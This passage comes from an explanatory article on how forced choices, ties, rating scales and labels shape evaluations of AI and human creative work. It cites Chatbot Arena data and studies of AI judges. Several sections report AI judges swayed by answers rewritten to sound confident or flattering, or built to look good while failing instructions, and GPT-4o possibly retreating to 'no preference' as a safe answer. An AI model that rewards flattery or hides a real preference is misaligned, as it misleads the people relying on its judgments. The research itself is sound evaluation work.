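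Whether forcing a choice gives a clearer result depends on which tie model is right. In the earlier example, 100 judges forced to choose give A a lead of 33 votes, or 3.3 standard errors. If Davidson's model is right, allowing ties and then dropping them leaves a lead of 23 among 70 votes, or 2.8 standard errors, so forcing gives the clearer result. If Rao and Kupper's model is right, dropping ties leaves a lead of 30 among 70 votes, or 3.6 standard errors, because the forced guesses add more noise than information.

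As a rough rule, making undecided judges choose helps only if they lean at least half as far as the decided judges. If the decided judges split 70 to 30, for example, the undecided ones have to split about 60 to 40. A tester can check this only by making the undecided judges choose and recording who they were.

### "Both are bad"

Chatbot Arena also let voters reject both answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters chose a tie 18.7 percent of the time and "both are bad" 17.0 percent. The total of 35.7 percent falls within the 30 to 40 percent of draws in the study by Tang and colleagues, so that range probably includes both kinds.

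Chen and colleagues explain the votes with a simple model in which each voter rejects both answers if neither meets the voter's threshold for acceptability, and otherwise picks the better one. A forced choice between the same answers would record a winner even when the voter found neither acceptable.

One analysis examined whether the threshold for voting "both are bad" changes over time, using 1.26 million votes on pairs of AI models that had stayed the same. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent on average. Yet in 2024, when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start, so a forced-choice test would probably have missed the change.

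Harder prompts don't seem to explain the increase, which was almost as large after the researchers allowed for the prompts' content and difficulty. It also appeared among returning voters, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues conclude that voters became harder to please as AI improved, but they can't tell from their data whether people raised their standards or became better at spotting flaws in the same answers.

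Across the whole site, an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78 percent against an average model from May 2023. But voters rejected both answers 20.6 percent of the time in the last month, compared with 19.4 percent in the first. A company looking only at win rates would see great progress and miss that the rejection rate had not fallen.

The "both are bad" button also loses information, because a judge can find two stories unpublishable and still prefer one. On the arena, the extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties hardly changed. Some of the voters who rejected both may have had a preference they could no longer record.

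The "both bad" button is also a poor measure of how often each side fails. Suppose 30 percent of an AI's stories and 20 percent of a human's are unacceptable, and the failures are unrelated. Both stories in a pair will be bad only 6 percent of the time. A publisher who took that figure as the AI's failure rate would underestimate that rate by a factor of five.

### Choose first, then say whether it mattered

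Testers can avoid most of these problems by asking judges for a forced choice first and then asking whether the choice mattered. Judges can't skip the comparison by calling a tie, and the tester still learns which choices to take seriously.

In the ferry test, 58 of 100 judges chose the AI story. Suppose the tester then asks, "Would you have minded getting the other story instead?" Of the 58, 15 say yes, and so do 25 of the 42 who chose the human story. The AI still has a 58 percent win rate, but the human story leads by 25 to 15 among the judges who would have minded. The other 60 judges split 43 to 17 for the AI story, which the tester needs to know to decide whether forcing a choice helped.

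The second question measures indifference imperfectly, because people may defend a choice they have just made, and some will say "yes" more readily than others, just as some avoid the tie button. A few placebo pairs would show how often judges say that a meaningless choice mattered. Testers could also ask how much a choice mattered, although that brings in the problems of rating scales.

Lam and colleagues tried the opposite order. They first asked people whether they had a preference, and those who said no had to try to tell the samples apart. Some could, so "no preference" doesn't always mean two things seem the same. This is especially true of stories, because readers can easily tell a comedy from a tragedy and still not care which one they get.

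How much a choice matters to a judge also doesn't show whether either work is good. In *Consumer Perceptions and Acceptability of Traditional Dishes Prepared with Provitamin A-Biofortified Maize*, people rated maize and sweet potato dishes on a five-point scale of faces before choosing between them. The researchers point out that someone may prefer one of two foods while disliking both. For AI, Chen and colleagues similarly recommend combining a forced choice with a separate judgment of whether each answer is acceptable.

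The acceptability question for each story could be "Would you keep reading?" The answers will become outdated as readers get used to better AI writing, so a test that runs for months should include some pairs that never change. Chen and colleagues showed that this can work. They used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much harsher people had become, then subtracted that from each model's results. This reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19.

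## Do choices and ratings give the same verdict?

Choices and ratings can give different verdicts. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025), 250 people rated human and AI art in one experiment, and 102 made forced choices in another. The forced choices revealed a preference for human art that the ratings did not reliably detect. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that rating works one at a time may not be sensitive enough to pick up such preferences.

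They may be right, but their experiments can't settle it. The two groups consisted of different people, who gave different kinds of answers and saw the art in different contexts. Putting a human painting beside an AI one may also create a preference that viewers wouldn't have when seeing each alone, in which case there was no existing preference for the ratings to detect.

### Are rating scales too insensitive?

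In principle, ratings aren't less sensitive than choices. Under Thurstone's law, the ferry test's win rate of 58 percent corresponds to a gap of 0.29 standard deviations. Detecting that gap takes about 411 choices, or 822 readings, since each choice involves two stories. If judges could report their impressions exactly as numbers, it would take about 260 ratings of each story, or 520 readings. Ratings would need fewer readings because they record the size of each impression, not just which one was larger.

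Real judges can't do this exactly, and some are harsher than others. If harshness varies as much as the impressions do, and different people rate each story, the rating test needs about 1,030 readings and the forced choice becomes more efficient. If the same people rate both stories, their harshness cancels out. A rating test's sensitivity therefore depends a lot on its design.

*Measuring Aesthetic Preferences of Neural Style Transfer* (2022) supports the argument for forced choice. The researchers collected 8,250 choices among 75 images made by neural style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the style of another. They report that forced choice was more precise than rating scales. But precision also depends on the amount of data, and each image appeared in an average of 220 choices.

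A rating test can also find no overall difference because real differences cancel out. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), people rated two AI and two human images from 1 to 5. The AI images averaged 3.3 and the human images 3.2, which is not a significant difference. But the AI image scored higher in the first pair (3.9 to 2.7), and the human image scored higher in the second (3.4 to 3.0). Both differences were significant, so the scale was sensitive enough to separate the images. (The scores for the four images would give averages of 3.45 for AI and 3.05 for human, so some people may have skipped an image.)

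Forced choice doesn't always favour human art. In a study by van Hees and colleagues, students choosing between unlabelled paintings preferred the AI ones. Whether people prefer human or AI art probably depends more on the works and the judges than on whether the judges choose or rate.

### The same experts under both formats

The best way to isolate the effect of the format is to have the same people judge the same works using both choices and ratings. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 150 Chinese paintings and 15 specialists from fine-arts academies. It is the most careful comparison of the two formats for art, though it did not compare AI work with human work.

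Five experts judged the 150 paintings, which were split equally among flower-and-bird, landscape and figure painting. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs within each category on the same five qualities, with a tie option. This produced 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons.

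The experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings and used Kendall's W to measure how similar the five rankings were. W is 0 when there is no agreement and 1 when all the rankings are identical. It averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, equivalent to average correlations between two experts' rankings of 0.74 and 0.62. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the difference tended to be larger for artistic conception, which is hard to define, than for colour.

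Part of this advantage comes from the amount of data. Each expert rated a painting only once for each quality but compared it with others about 24 times, so one careless comparison had little effect on its rank. A fairer test converts the ratings into choices, so that a painting rated 4 "beats" one rated 3, and checks how often the experts agree about the same pairs. Agreement was still higher for comparisons (kappa = 0.37) than for ratings (0.31), though neither figure is high.

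Two other features of the study may have helped the comparisons. The experts made them second, when they already knew the paintings. All 15 experts chose the painting labelled A in more than half of their comparisons, and one did so 70 percent of the time. Unless A was the better painting more often, this suggests a bias towards one side of the screen. If the five experts who compared each pair all saw it in the same arrangement, a shared bias would make them agree for a reason unrelated to the paintings.

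The comparisons also took far more of the experts' time, about 108 hours compared with about 7 for the ratings. A standard formula for the reliability of averages suggests that about nine experts giving ratings would produce as stable a ranking as five experts making comparisons. Nine experts per category would need less than 13 hours in total to rate the paintings. A researcher with plenty of judges may therefore do better with ratings, while one who can find only five suitable experts may prefer comparisons, even though they take longer.

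### Giving comparisons a fixed level

The experts' comparisons only measure the paintings relative to one another, so they can't show whether even the best painting is good. The ratings do show how good a painting is, because the experts had a written description of each score from 1 to 5. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the comparisons to rank the paintings and a few of the ratings to set the scale.

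For each category and quality, they proceeded as follows:

1. They picked three to six "anchor" paintings whose average ratings were near 2, 3 or 4 and on which the experts agreed most closely.
2. They gave every painting the same starting Elo rating and went through the comparisons. After each one, the winner gained points and the loser lost some, with larger changes for surprising results.
3. After each pass through all the comparisons, they moved every anchor 15 percent of the way back to a target set by its expert rating. An anchor that had drifted 100 points from its target moved back 15. The targets for ratings of 2, 3 and 4 were 400 points apart.
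4. After 150 passes, they converted the Elo ratings to scores between 1 and 5 with an S-shaped curve fitted to the anchors.

A painting that usually beats the level 3 anchors and usually loses to the level 4 anchors scores between 3 and 4, even if the experts' own ratings of it were scattered.

To check the method, Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with Davidson's model of ties. With anchors, the two sets of scores differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without them. The choice of formula therefore makes little difference, but the scores could still be wrong, because both calculations used the same comparisons and anchors. If the experts were too generous to the anchor paintings, every score would be too high. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors define a scale the experts agree on, not a universal one.

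The same method could address a basic weakness of tests of AI writing. A magazine could include a few stories that its editors agreed were just good enough to print, and judges could compare the AI stories with those as well as with the human reference. An AI story that usually beat the borderline stories would pass an acceptability threshold without the judges having to rate anything.

### Averages and majorities

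Choices and ratings can disagree even when every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose 100 judges rate both ferry stories from 1 to 5:

| Judges | Human story | AI story |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 3 |
| 40 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 3.2 | 3.8 |

In a forced choice, 60 of the 100 judges would pick the human story. But the AI story has the higher average rating, because an average gives more weight to strong preferences. The 40 judges who prefer the AI story rate it three points higher, while the other 60 rate the human story only one point higher.

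A three-point gap between ratings does not always mean a stronger preference than a one-point gap, which weakens the case for using ratings to measure how strongly people feel. The larger gap may only mean that a judge uses more of the scale. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) makes this a central objection to averaging, because a judge who spreads their scores widely has more influence on which work wins than one who keeps them close together.

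Rounding can also reverse a result. Suppose a judge's private impressions run from 0 to 5, and the judge rounds each one up to a whole number. One writer's stories all strike the judge as a 2.9, so they all get a 3. Half of another writer's stories strike the judge as a 2.1 and half as a 3.1, so they get 3s and 4s. The judge likes the first writer's stories better on average, by 2.9 to 2.6, but the second writer has the higher average rating, by 3.5 to 3. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that such a reversal can happen only when the average impressions are less than a point apart. Average ratings of AI and human work are often that close.

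They recommend a continuous scale and examples of the best and worst possible work, so that all judges share the same end points. Such examples are feasible in translation, where an expert can supply a correct version, but nobody can say what the best possible story about a late ferry would be. The experts who judged the Chinese paintings saw reference works for the different score levels before they started and could look at them again at any time. Even so, the experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were either 1 or 5, the two extremes, ranged from 10 to 81 percent. Some of them were rating different categories of painting, which may explain part of the spread, but references don't make everyone use the numbers the same way.

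### Asking which writer is better

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky don't think choosing between individual stories solves the problem, because a model can win most comparisons but occasionally fail disastrously. They suggest letting judges read several stories by each writer and then asking them for the percentage chance that one is the better writer. Each judge can then decide how much the occasional failures matter.

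Ninety paid participants read five human stories and five stories by each of four versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The versions, from smallest to largest, were Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. The participants also rated the stories from 1 to 5.

| Comparison | Lead in average rating | Average stated chance that the first is the better writer |
|---|---|---|
| Babbage over Ada | 0.64 | 69% |
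| Curie over Babbage | 0.32 (not significant) | 63% |
| Davinci over Curie | 0.24 (not significant) | 58% |
| Human over Ada | 0.82 | 58% |
| Human over Davinci | −0.39 | 54% (not significant) |

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected each model to beat the next smaller one, the human writers to beat Ada, and the human writers and Davinci to do equally well. The percentages matched all five expectations, while the ratings matched only two.

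The ratings did better than this suggests. They put the four models in the expected order, but two of the differences between models weren't significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reply that their tests had ample statistical power. But they calculated power from the observed differences, and differences of that size would have been significant in a test with ample power to detect them.

They also count it as an error that Davinci got higher ratings than the human writers, because earlier research had found that people couldn't tell the two apart. But that research tested whether people could identify AI writing, not which writing they preferred. General audiences have mostly leaned towards AI work in later blind tests, so the ratings may have been right.

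The percentages are hard to reconcile. The judges gave Babbage a 69 percent chance of being better than Ada, but gave the human writers only a 58 percent chance. If the human writers were about as good as Davinci, the best of the four models, they should have beaten Ada by more than Babbage did.

The objections to averaging are still sound, but the reversals they concern may be uncommon when there is plenty of data. The annual WMT machine translation contest used rankings until 2016, when its organisers tried ratings from 0 to 100. According to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, the two methods ordered the systems so similarly that the contest switched to ratings the next year. More recent work has favoured comparisons again. Song and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that people agreed more when they judged translations side by side than when they marked errors in one translation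 at a time.

### Works seen alone and works seen together

So far the problem has been how judges turn impressions into answers, but seeing two works together can also change the impressions themselves. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer who would use a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 programs in KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only 10 but had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and others saw just one, and all of them said what salary they would offer. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

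| | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programs, grades of 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 programs, grades of 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Students offered the experienced candidate more when they saw both candidates, but they offered the candidate with good grades more when each student saw only one. Hsee argues that some qualities are hard to evaluate alone. The students knew what a grade average of 4.9 meant at their own university, but they could not tell whether 70 programs was a lot until they could compare it with the other candidate's 10. When Hsee asked how well they understood each number, they reported a much clearer idea of the grades. The experienced candidate's $2,000 lead when students saw both was not statistically significant, but the change between conditions was.

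Neither judging items side by side nor judging them separately is always better. In another experiment, Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dishes valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Comparison corrected a mistake here, but it can also draw attention to a difference that would never matter to someone who owned only one of the items.

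Readers can easily notice a spelling mistake in a single story. Originality is harder to evaluate, because a reader who has seen only one AI story may not realise how many others have the same kind of ending. If so, separate ratings would give too much weight to clean prose, and a comparison with a more surprising human story might correct this. But a comparison could also make a good but rough human story look worse beside a smooth AI one than it would alone. The hypothesis doesn't predict which effect would be larger. Testers could ask readers what they struggle to evaluate, as Hsee did.

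Hsee and colleagues also point out that the type of answer and the way people see the options are separate matters. For stories, this gives four possible tests:

| | Judge makes a decision | Judge gives a number |
|---|---|---|
| One story alone | "Would you print this?" | Ordinary rating |
| Two stories together | Forced choice | Two ratings side by side |

The two art experiments by Jacobs and colleagues changed both whether people chose between works or rated them and whether they saw the works side by side or one at a time. A third group that rated human and AI works side by side would have helped to show which change made the choices and ratings conflict.

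Most rating tests also let judges compare works. Someone who rates twenty stories in a row can compare each with the ones before it, so a decent story may get a 4 after three bad ones and a 3 after three good ones. Giving each judge a different random order evens this out, but removing the effect completely requires using only each judge's first rating, which is expensive.

### How often do the formats conflict?

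The most often repeated figure for disagreement between choices and ratings is about 60 percent. It comes from *Peering Through Preferences*, in which Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) studied answers by Alpaca-7B, a small language model that is now far out of date. Paid workers rated individual answers from 1 to 7, and workers also compared 500 pairs of the same answers, with a tie option. Bansal and colleagues then checked whether the answer with the higher rating also won the comparison.

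| Result for the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same verdict | 40.6% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

Choices and ratings gave different verdicts on 59 percent of pairs, but they rarely produced opposite winners. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

Much of this conflict could be ordinary disagreement between different people, because Bansal and colleagues report using 26 workers, 13 for each format. Researchers sometimes describe it as people contradicting themselves. Zhao and colleagues, for example, write that the ratings and rankings came from the same annotators.

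The study's own figures suggest that changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. One worker's comparisons scored 62.7 percent against the majority verdict of three others, with a pair counted as half right when only one side called it a tie. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives 63.1 percent. This isn't an exact test, because the second figure uses combined verdicts from several people on both sides, which should agree more than a single worker does with a group. The format may therefore still have had some effect, but probably a much smaller one than the 59 percent suggests.

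The evidence of self-contradiction is better for AI judges, because Bansal and colleagues used the same model for both formats. GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and comparisons conflicted on 58 percent of pairs, and GPT-4's on 50 percent. Ties again caused most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's conflicts, and its ratings and comparisons favored opposite winners only 9 percent of the time.

They also had workers rate two answers side by side. These ratings conflicted with separate ratings on 58 percent of pairs, almost as often as choices had. Workers gave numbers both times, so seeing the answers together may matter more than whether workers rate or choose. But we can't tell how much of the conflict was chance without knowing how often a second round of separate ratings would have conflicted with the first.

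The format did affect a larger result. Bansal and colleagues trained one scoring program on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca wrote 64 answers to each new question, and each program picked the one it scored highest. People then judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, the comparison-trained program's picks won 45.1 percent of the time, the rating-trained program's picks 39.2 percent, and random Alpaca answers 33.9 percent. When people rated the answers instead, the rating-trained program was only slightly ahead. A developer who both trains and tests a model with comparisons may therefore overestimate how much the model has improved.

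### AI judges and surface features

Many developers now use AI judges because they are cheaper than people, and the format affects their verdicts too. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four AI judges evaluate pairs of answers. The researchers then rewrote each losing answer to sound more confident, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts, and had the judges evaluate the pairs again. The rewriting reversed the verdict about 35 percent of the time when the judges compared the two answers directly, but only 9 percent of the time when they scored each answer separately.

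Stable verdicts don't show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that gave everything the same score would be stable too. Tripathi and colleagues tested accuracy with instructions that a program could verify, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Before any changes to the answers' style, judges could usually tell which answer broke the instructions, whether they compared the two or scored them separately. After the researchers made the worse answer sound more confident, the comparisons became much less accurate, while the separate scores barely changed. When both answers followed all the instructions, the judges gave them equal scores at least 85 percent of the time but called a tie in at most 7 percent of comparisons, though ties were allowed.

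*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness, but also an advantage for comparisons. The study measured how often AI judges agreed with human verdicts on two sets of answers. One set contained ordinary answers. In the other, each pair included an answer designed to look good while failing to follow the instructions.

| AI judge | Deceptive answers, scored separately | Deceptive answers, compared | Ordinary answers, scored separately | Ordinary answers, compared |
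|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Four judges did better with separate scores on deceptive answers and with comparisons on ordinary ones. A fifth, a small Llama model, did better with separate scores on both. Comparisons may have done better on ordinary answers partly because separate scores often tie even when people prefer one answer.

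The AI judges often noticed the flaw and still chose the wrong answer. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer. They therefore had the AI judge assess each answer separately in writing before comparing the two. On the deceptive answers, this raised the Llama model's accuracy from 49 to 71 percent but barely changed GPT-4o's. On the ordinary answers, GPT-4o was as accurate as it was with plain comparisons.

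None of these judges is a current model. The results may not apply to people, and they don't transfer easily to fiction. A confident tone is irrelevant to whether an answer has three paragraphs, but it can help make a narrator convincing. If an AI judge changes its verdict when a story becomes more elaborate, it may be reacting to a superficial feature or to the style, which is part of what it is supposed to judge.

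### Choosing a format

A forced choice shows which of two works people would pick if they had both, as when a designer chooses between two illustrations or someone asks a music generator for two songs and keeps one. A separate rating shows how much people like a work when they come across it alone. This is closer to the experience of reading a novel, since readers rarely compare a chapter with another version of it.

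Jacobs and colleagues argue that comparative designs are closer to how people encounter art in the real world. This is plausible for a gallery wall or a page of stock images, but less so for a film or a book. A reader choosing between two novels in a shop usually sees only their covers and first pages, then spends days reading only one. A publisher might use forced choice to test the opening paragraphs and ratings from separate groups of readers to test the whole book.

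When testers need both choices and ratings, they should collect the ratings first, because a judge who has seen two stories together can no longer judge either one alone. If the human story then wins most choices but the AI story has the higher average rating, the testers should look at the individual ratings before declaring a winner. The AI story may have a smaller but more enthusiastic audience, which would matter to a publisher. Or the people who prefer it may give more 5s in general, which the testers can check by looking at their ratings of other stories.

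## How do the points and labels on a scale change the result?

Suppose the hundred judges of the ferry stories make a graded comparison instead of a forced choice. Sixty say the AI story is slightly better, which counts as +1, and 40 say the human story is much better, which counts as −3. The AI story has a win rate of 60 percent, but the average grade is (60 × 1 − 40 × 3)/100 = −0.6, which favours the human story.

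Researchers who test synthetic speech use a scale like this one. In the listeners' instructions for *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), "slightly better" scores 1, "better" scores 2 and "much better" scores 3, with matching negative scores and a 0 for "no difference". *TTSDS2* (2025), a benchmark for speech generators, recommends such comparisons when ratings of single recordings cluster near the top of the scale. Without the plain "better" option, "much better" would presumably score 2, and the same hundred opinions about the ferry stories would average −0.2.

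### Is "much better" worth three times "slightly better"?

Judges only tell us the order of the levels, and the researcher chose to make "much" worth three times "slightly". In the ferry example that choice hardly affects the result, because the human story leads whenever "much" is worth more than one and a half times "slightly". A researcher can publish that break-even ratio and let readers decide whether the true ratio is likely to exceed it.

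When people rate single works, too, the step from 2 to 3 may be larger or smaller than the step from 4 to 5. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert" scales, whose answers run in order, such as from "disagree" to "agree". Every article that analysed ordered answers treated them as ordinary numbers. Liddell and Kruschke show that this can make groups appear to differ when they don't, hide real differences, and even reverse which group scores higher. Averaging several ratings doesn't solve the problem. A blog post about the article, also called *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), describes two films whose ranking depends on the analysis.

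They recommend an ordered-probit model, which extends Thurstone's idea to ratings. Each judge has a private impression of the story and gives it a 3 if the impression falls between two thresholds. The computer estimates the thresholds from the data instead of assuming that they are evenly spaced:

P(rating is k) = Φ((tₖ − m)/s) − Φ((tₖ₋₁ − m)/s)

Here m is the typical impression of the story, s is how widely impressions vary, tₖ is the threshold between ratings k and k + 1, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point.

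To see how a reversal happens, suppose the thresholds are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Impressions of the human story centre on 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Impressions of the AI story centre on 4.5 but vary five times as much. A hundred judges would give roughly these ratings:

| Story | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 0 | 16 | 68 | 16 | 4.00 |
| AI | 11 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 50 | 3.84 |

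The human story has the higher average rating, although the typical impression of the AI story is better. This is because readers who disliked the AI story could rate it as low as 1, while readers who loved it could not rate it above 5. If each reader's impressions of the two stories were unrelated, about 58 percent of readers would choose the AI story.

An ordered-probit model that allows the two spreads to differ could recover the AI story's lead, but it would assume that the enthusiasts' impressions extend as far above the middle as the critics' fall below it. Ratings that stop at 5 can't confirm that assumption.

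Researchers disagree about how often this matters. Jones (2021) cites older work suggesting that ordinary analysis loses little when a scale has five or more levels, but also notes that later work found serious errors. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data*, simulated ratings of computer-generated text. An ordinal model with 50 texts detected differences about as well as a linear model with 100. However, the simulated ratings came from an ordinal model, which favoured the ordinal analysis, so the advantage may be smaller with real ratings. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a practical tutorial on ordinal models.

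The simplest fix is to publish how many judges gave each answer. The counts for the ferry stories show two groups of readers, 60 who slightly preferred the AI's story and 40 who much preferred the human's. Neither the win rate nor the average reveals these groups. A bell curve would also fit the counts badly, so an ordinal model would help little with this pair.

### How many points should a scale have?

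A scale with few points forces judges to round their impressions, which adds noise. Suppose impressions have a standard deviation of one point on a scale from 1 to 5. Rounding to whole points adds about 8 percent to the variance of the ratings, so the test needs about 8 percent more judges than it would with unrounded ratings. Offering only 1, 3 and 5 raises both figures to about 33 percent, while allowing half points lowers them to about 2 percent. A five-point scale is therefore clearly better than a three-point one, but going up to nine points helps only slightly.

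Half points may be more useful when most of the works are good. *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2019) allowed them on a scale from 1 to 5 because they gave slightly finer resolution near the top.

Experiments with people haven't established a best number of scale points. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) review the evidence and call it inconclusive. Some studies found that more points made ratings more consistent, while others found that very fine scales made them less consistent.

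Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students rate the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from tests of summaries, moral choices, offensive language and other matters. The reliability of the students' average rating was 0.96, 0.94 and 0.95 respectively, where 1 is perfect. These figures are so close partly because averaging 12 people's ratings removes most of the noise. They imply reliabilities of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single student.

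Ratings were least consistent on the 0-to-10 scale, but this probably isn't a reason to avoid it. The drop came from the six men, while the six women were about as consistent on that scale as on the others. The students could also use fractions on every scale, so the experiment tested the size of the numbers more than how many answers were possible.

Extra levels may make AI judges' comparisons less accurate. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that a small Llama model matched human choices 80 percent of the time with two levels and 77 percent with five. The strength of the model's preference was also closer to the average of several people's choices with two levels.

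### Should there be a middle answer?

If a graded comparison has no middle answer, judges who see no difference have to call one story slightly better. That grade then combines weak preferences with guesses, much as a forced choice does. Suppose 30 of the 60 judges who slightly favoured the AI ferry story would have chosen "no difference" if they could. With that option, the human story would lead by 40 to 30, and the AI's win rate, excluding ties, would fall from 60 to 43 percent.

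AI models can react far more strongly to a midpoint. Earlier researchers had asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison for 11 countries with two graded scales. GPT-4o's answers produced a ranking of the countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but not on a five-point scale, where it chose "no preference" for every pair.

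This doesn't prove that GPT-4o was indifferent. It may have learned that neutrality is the safe answer to such a question, and the forced answers may have revealed a weak but real tendency. A tester who saw only one scale would have had no reason to suspect either problem.

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues asked five AI models to judge 600 pairs of cover letters. Each pair expressed contrasting cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Switching among four-, five- and six-point scales had a small but statistically significant effect on the answers for five of the six cultural dimensions. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering often had a much larger effect.

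These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, not people. People often state a preference even between identical potato chips, so human judges are unlikely to all choose a midpoint.

On a rating scale for single works, the middle point can mean "average", "mixed" or "I can't tell". Testers can reduce the confusion by labelling that point and offering a separate answer for questions that don't apply.

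### How do labels change an answer?

The numbers on a rating scale can change how people interpret its verbal labels. Jo and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment that compared scales with the same verbal end points but different numbers. People chose the lower half less often when the numbers ran from −5 to +5 than from 0 to 10. A 0 at the bottom suggested the absence of a quality, while a −5 suggested its opposite. A reader rating how moving a story is might therefore take a lowest score of 0 to mean "not moving" and one of −5 to mean "off-putting".

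Verbal labels vary too. The lowest rating is "bad" in *TTSDS2* but "poor" in *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech*, whose next label up is "bad". Even when tests use the same labels, the steps between them may not seem equal to people, and translating the labels can change the spacing. So a 2 in one test may not mean the same as a 2 in another.

Jo and colleagues tested how much such choices affect AI judges. They had five recent models rate the political leaning, sentiment or toxicity of 11,700 texts, using 16 versions of the scale. The versions had from 3 to 21 points, and some allowed decimals or included negative numbers. Changing one feature of the scale moved a text's score by about a tenth of the scale on average and put about 20 percent of texts in a different category (low, middle or high). Some of this was unavoidable rounding, since a score of 30 on a scale from 0 to 100 has no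 exact equivalent on a three-point scale.

Toxicity ratings changed most, with 29 to 40 percent of texts switching category. The models seem to have read 0 as "not toxic" even when it was the middle of the scale, which pushed many texts into the upper half. Detailed scoring instructions made almost no difference. For a quality that ranges from absent to strong, Jo and colleagues recommend starting the scale at "absent" and avoiding negative numbers. Negative numbers make more sense in a graded comparison, where the two sides are opposites.

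### One question or several?

A single score for "How good is this story?" can hide opposite changes in different qualities. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, asked six small AI models to write stories, either with all the instructions at once or with instructions given one at a time, revising as they went. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI judges scored the stories written from complete instructions 0.48 points higher for structure but 0.08 points lower for originality.

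Three volunteers also rated 100 of the stories, seeing the two versions of each side by side:

| Quality | Agreement among the volunteers | All instructions at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft | 0.23 | 3.56 | 3.10 |
| Structure | 0.20 | 3.51 | 2.99 |
| Genre effectiveness | 0.21 | 3.64 | 3.29 |
| Characterization | 0.08 | 3.20 | 3.00 |
| Originality | 0.04 | 3.26 | 3.07 |

Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (which works much like kappa), was poor for every quality and close to chance for originality. Yet the average ratings clearly favoured the complete instructions for craft, structure and genre. Harsh and generous volunteers can still prefer the same version, and averaging over 50 pairs removes much of the remaining noise. These ratings are therefore useful for comparing the two methods but are poor evidence of any one story's quality.

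The researchers also collected graded comparisons of 30 other pairs. For each pair, one person chose among "A clearly better", "A slightly better", a tie and the two matching answers for B, first for following the instructions and then for overall quality. An AI judge chose the same winner as the person, or also chose a tie, 63 percent of the time on instructions but only 40 percent on overall quality, which is little better than guessing among three outcomes. Because the ratings and the graded comparisons covered different stories, the study can't show whether the two formats would give the same results. It also included no human writing.

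Separate questions help only if judges can tell the qualities apart. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans*, Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to judge short AI texts on ten qualities. Participants struggled to distinguish readability from fluency, and comprehensibility from understandability. When judges treat two labels as the same quality, adding up the scores counts that quality twice. Almost half the participants also found it hard to say whether a text was "honest", partly because they didn't know what the author intended.

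### Does it matter what else the judges see?

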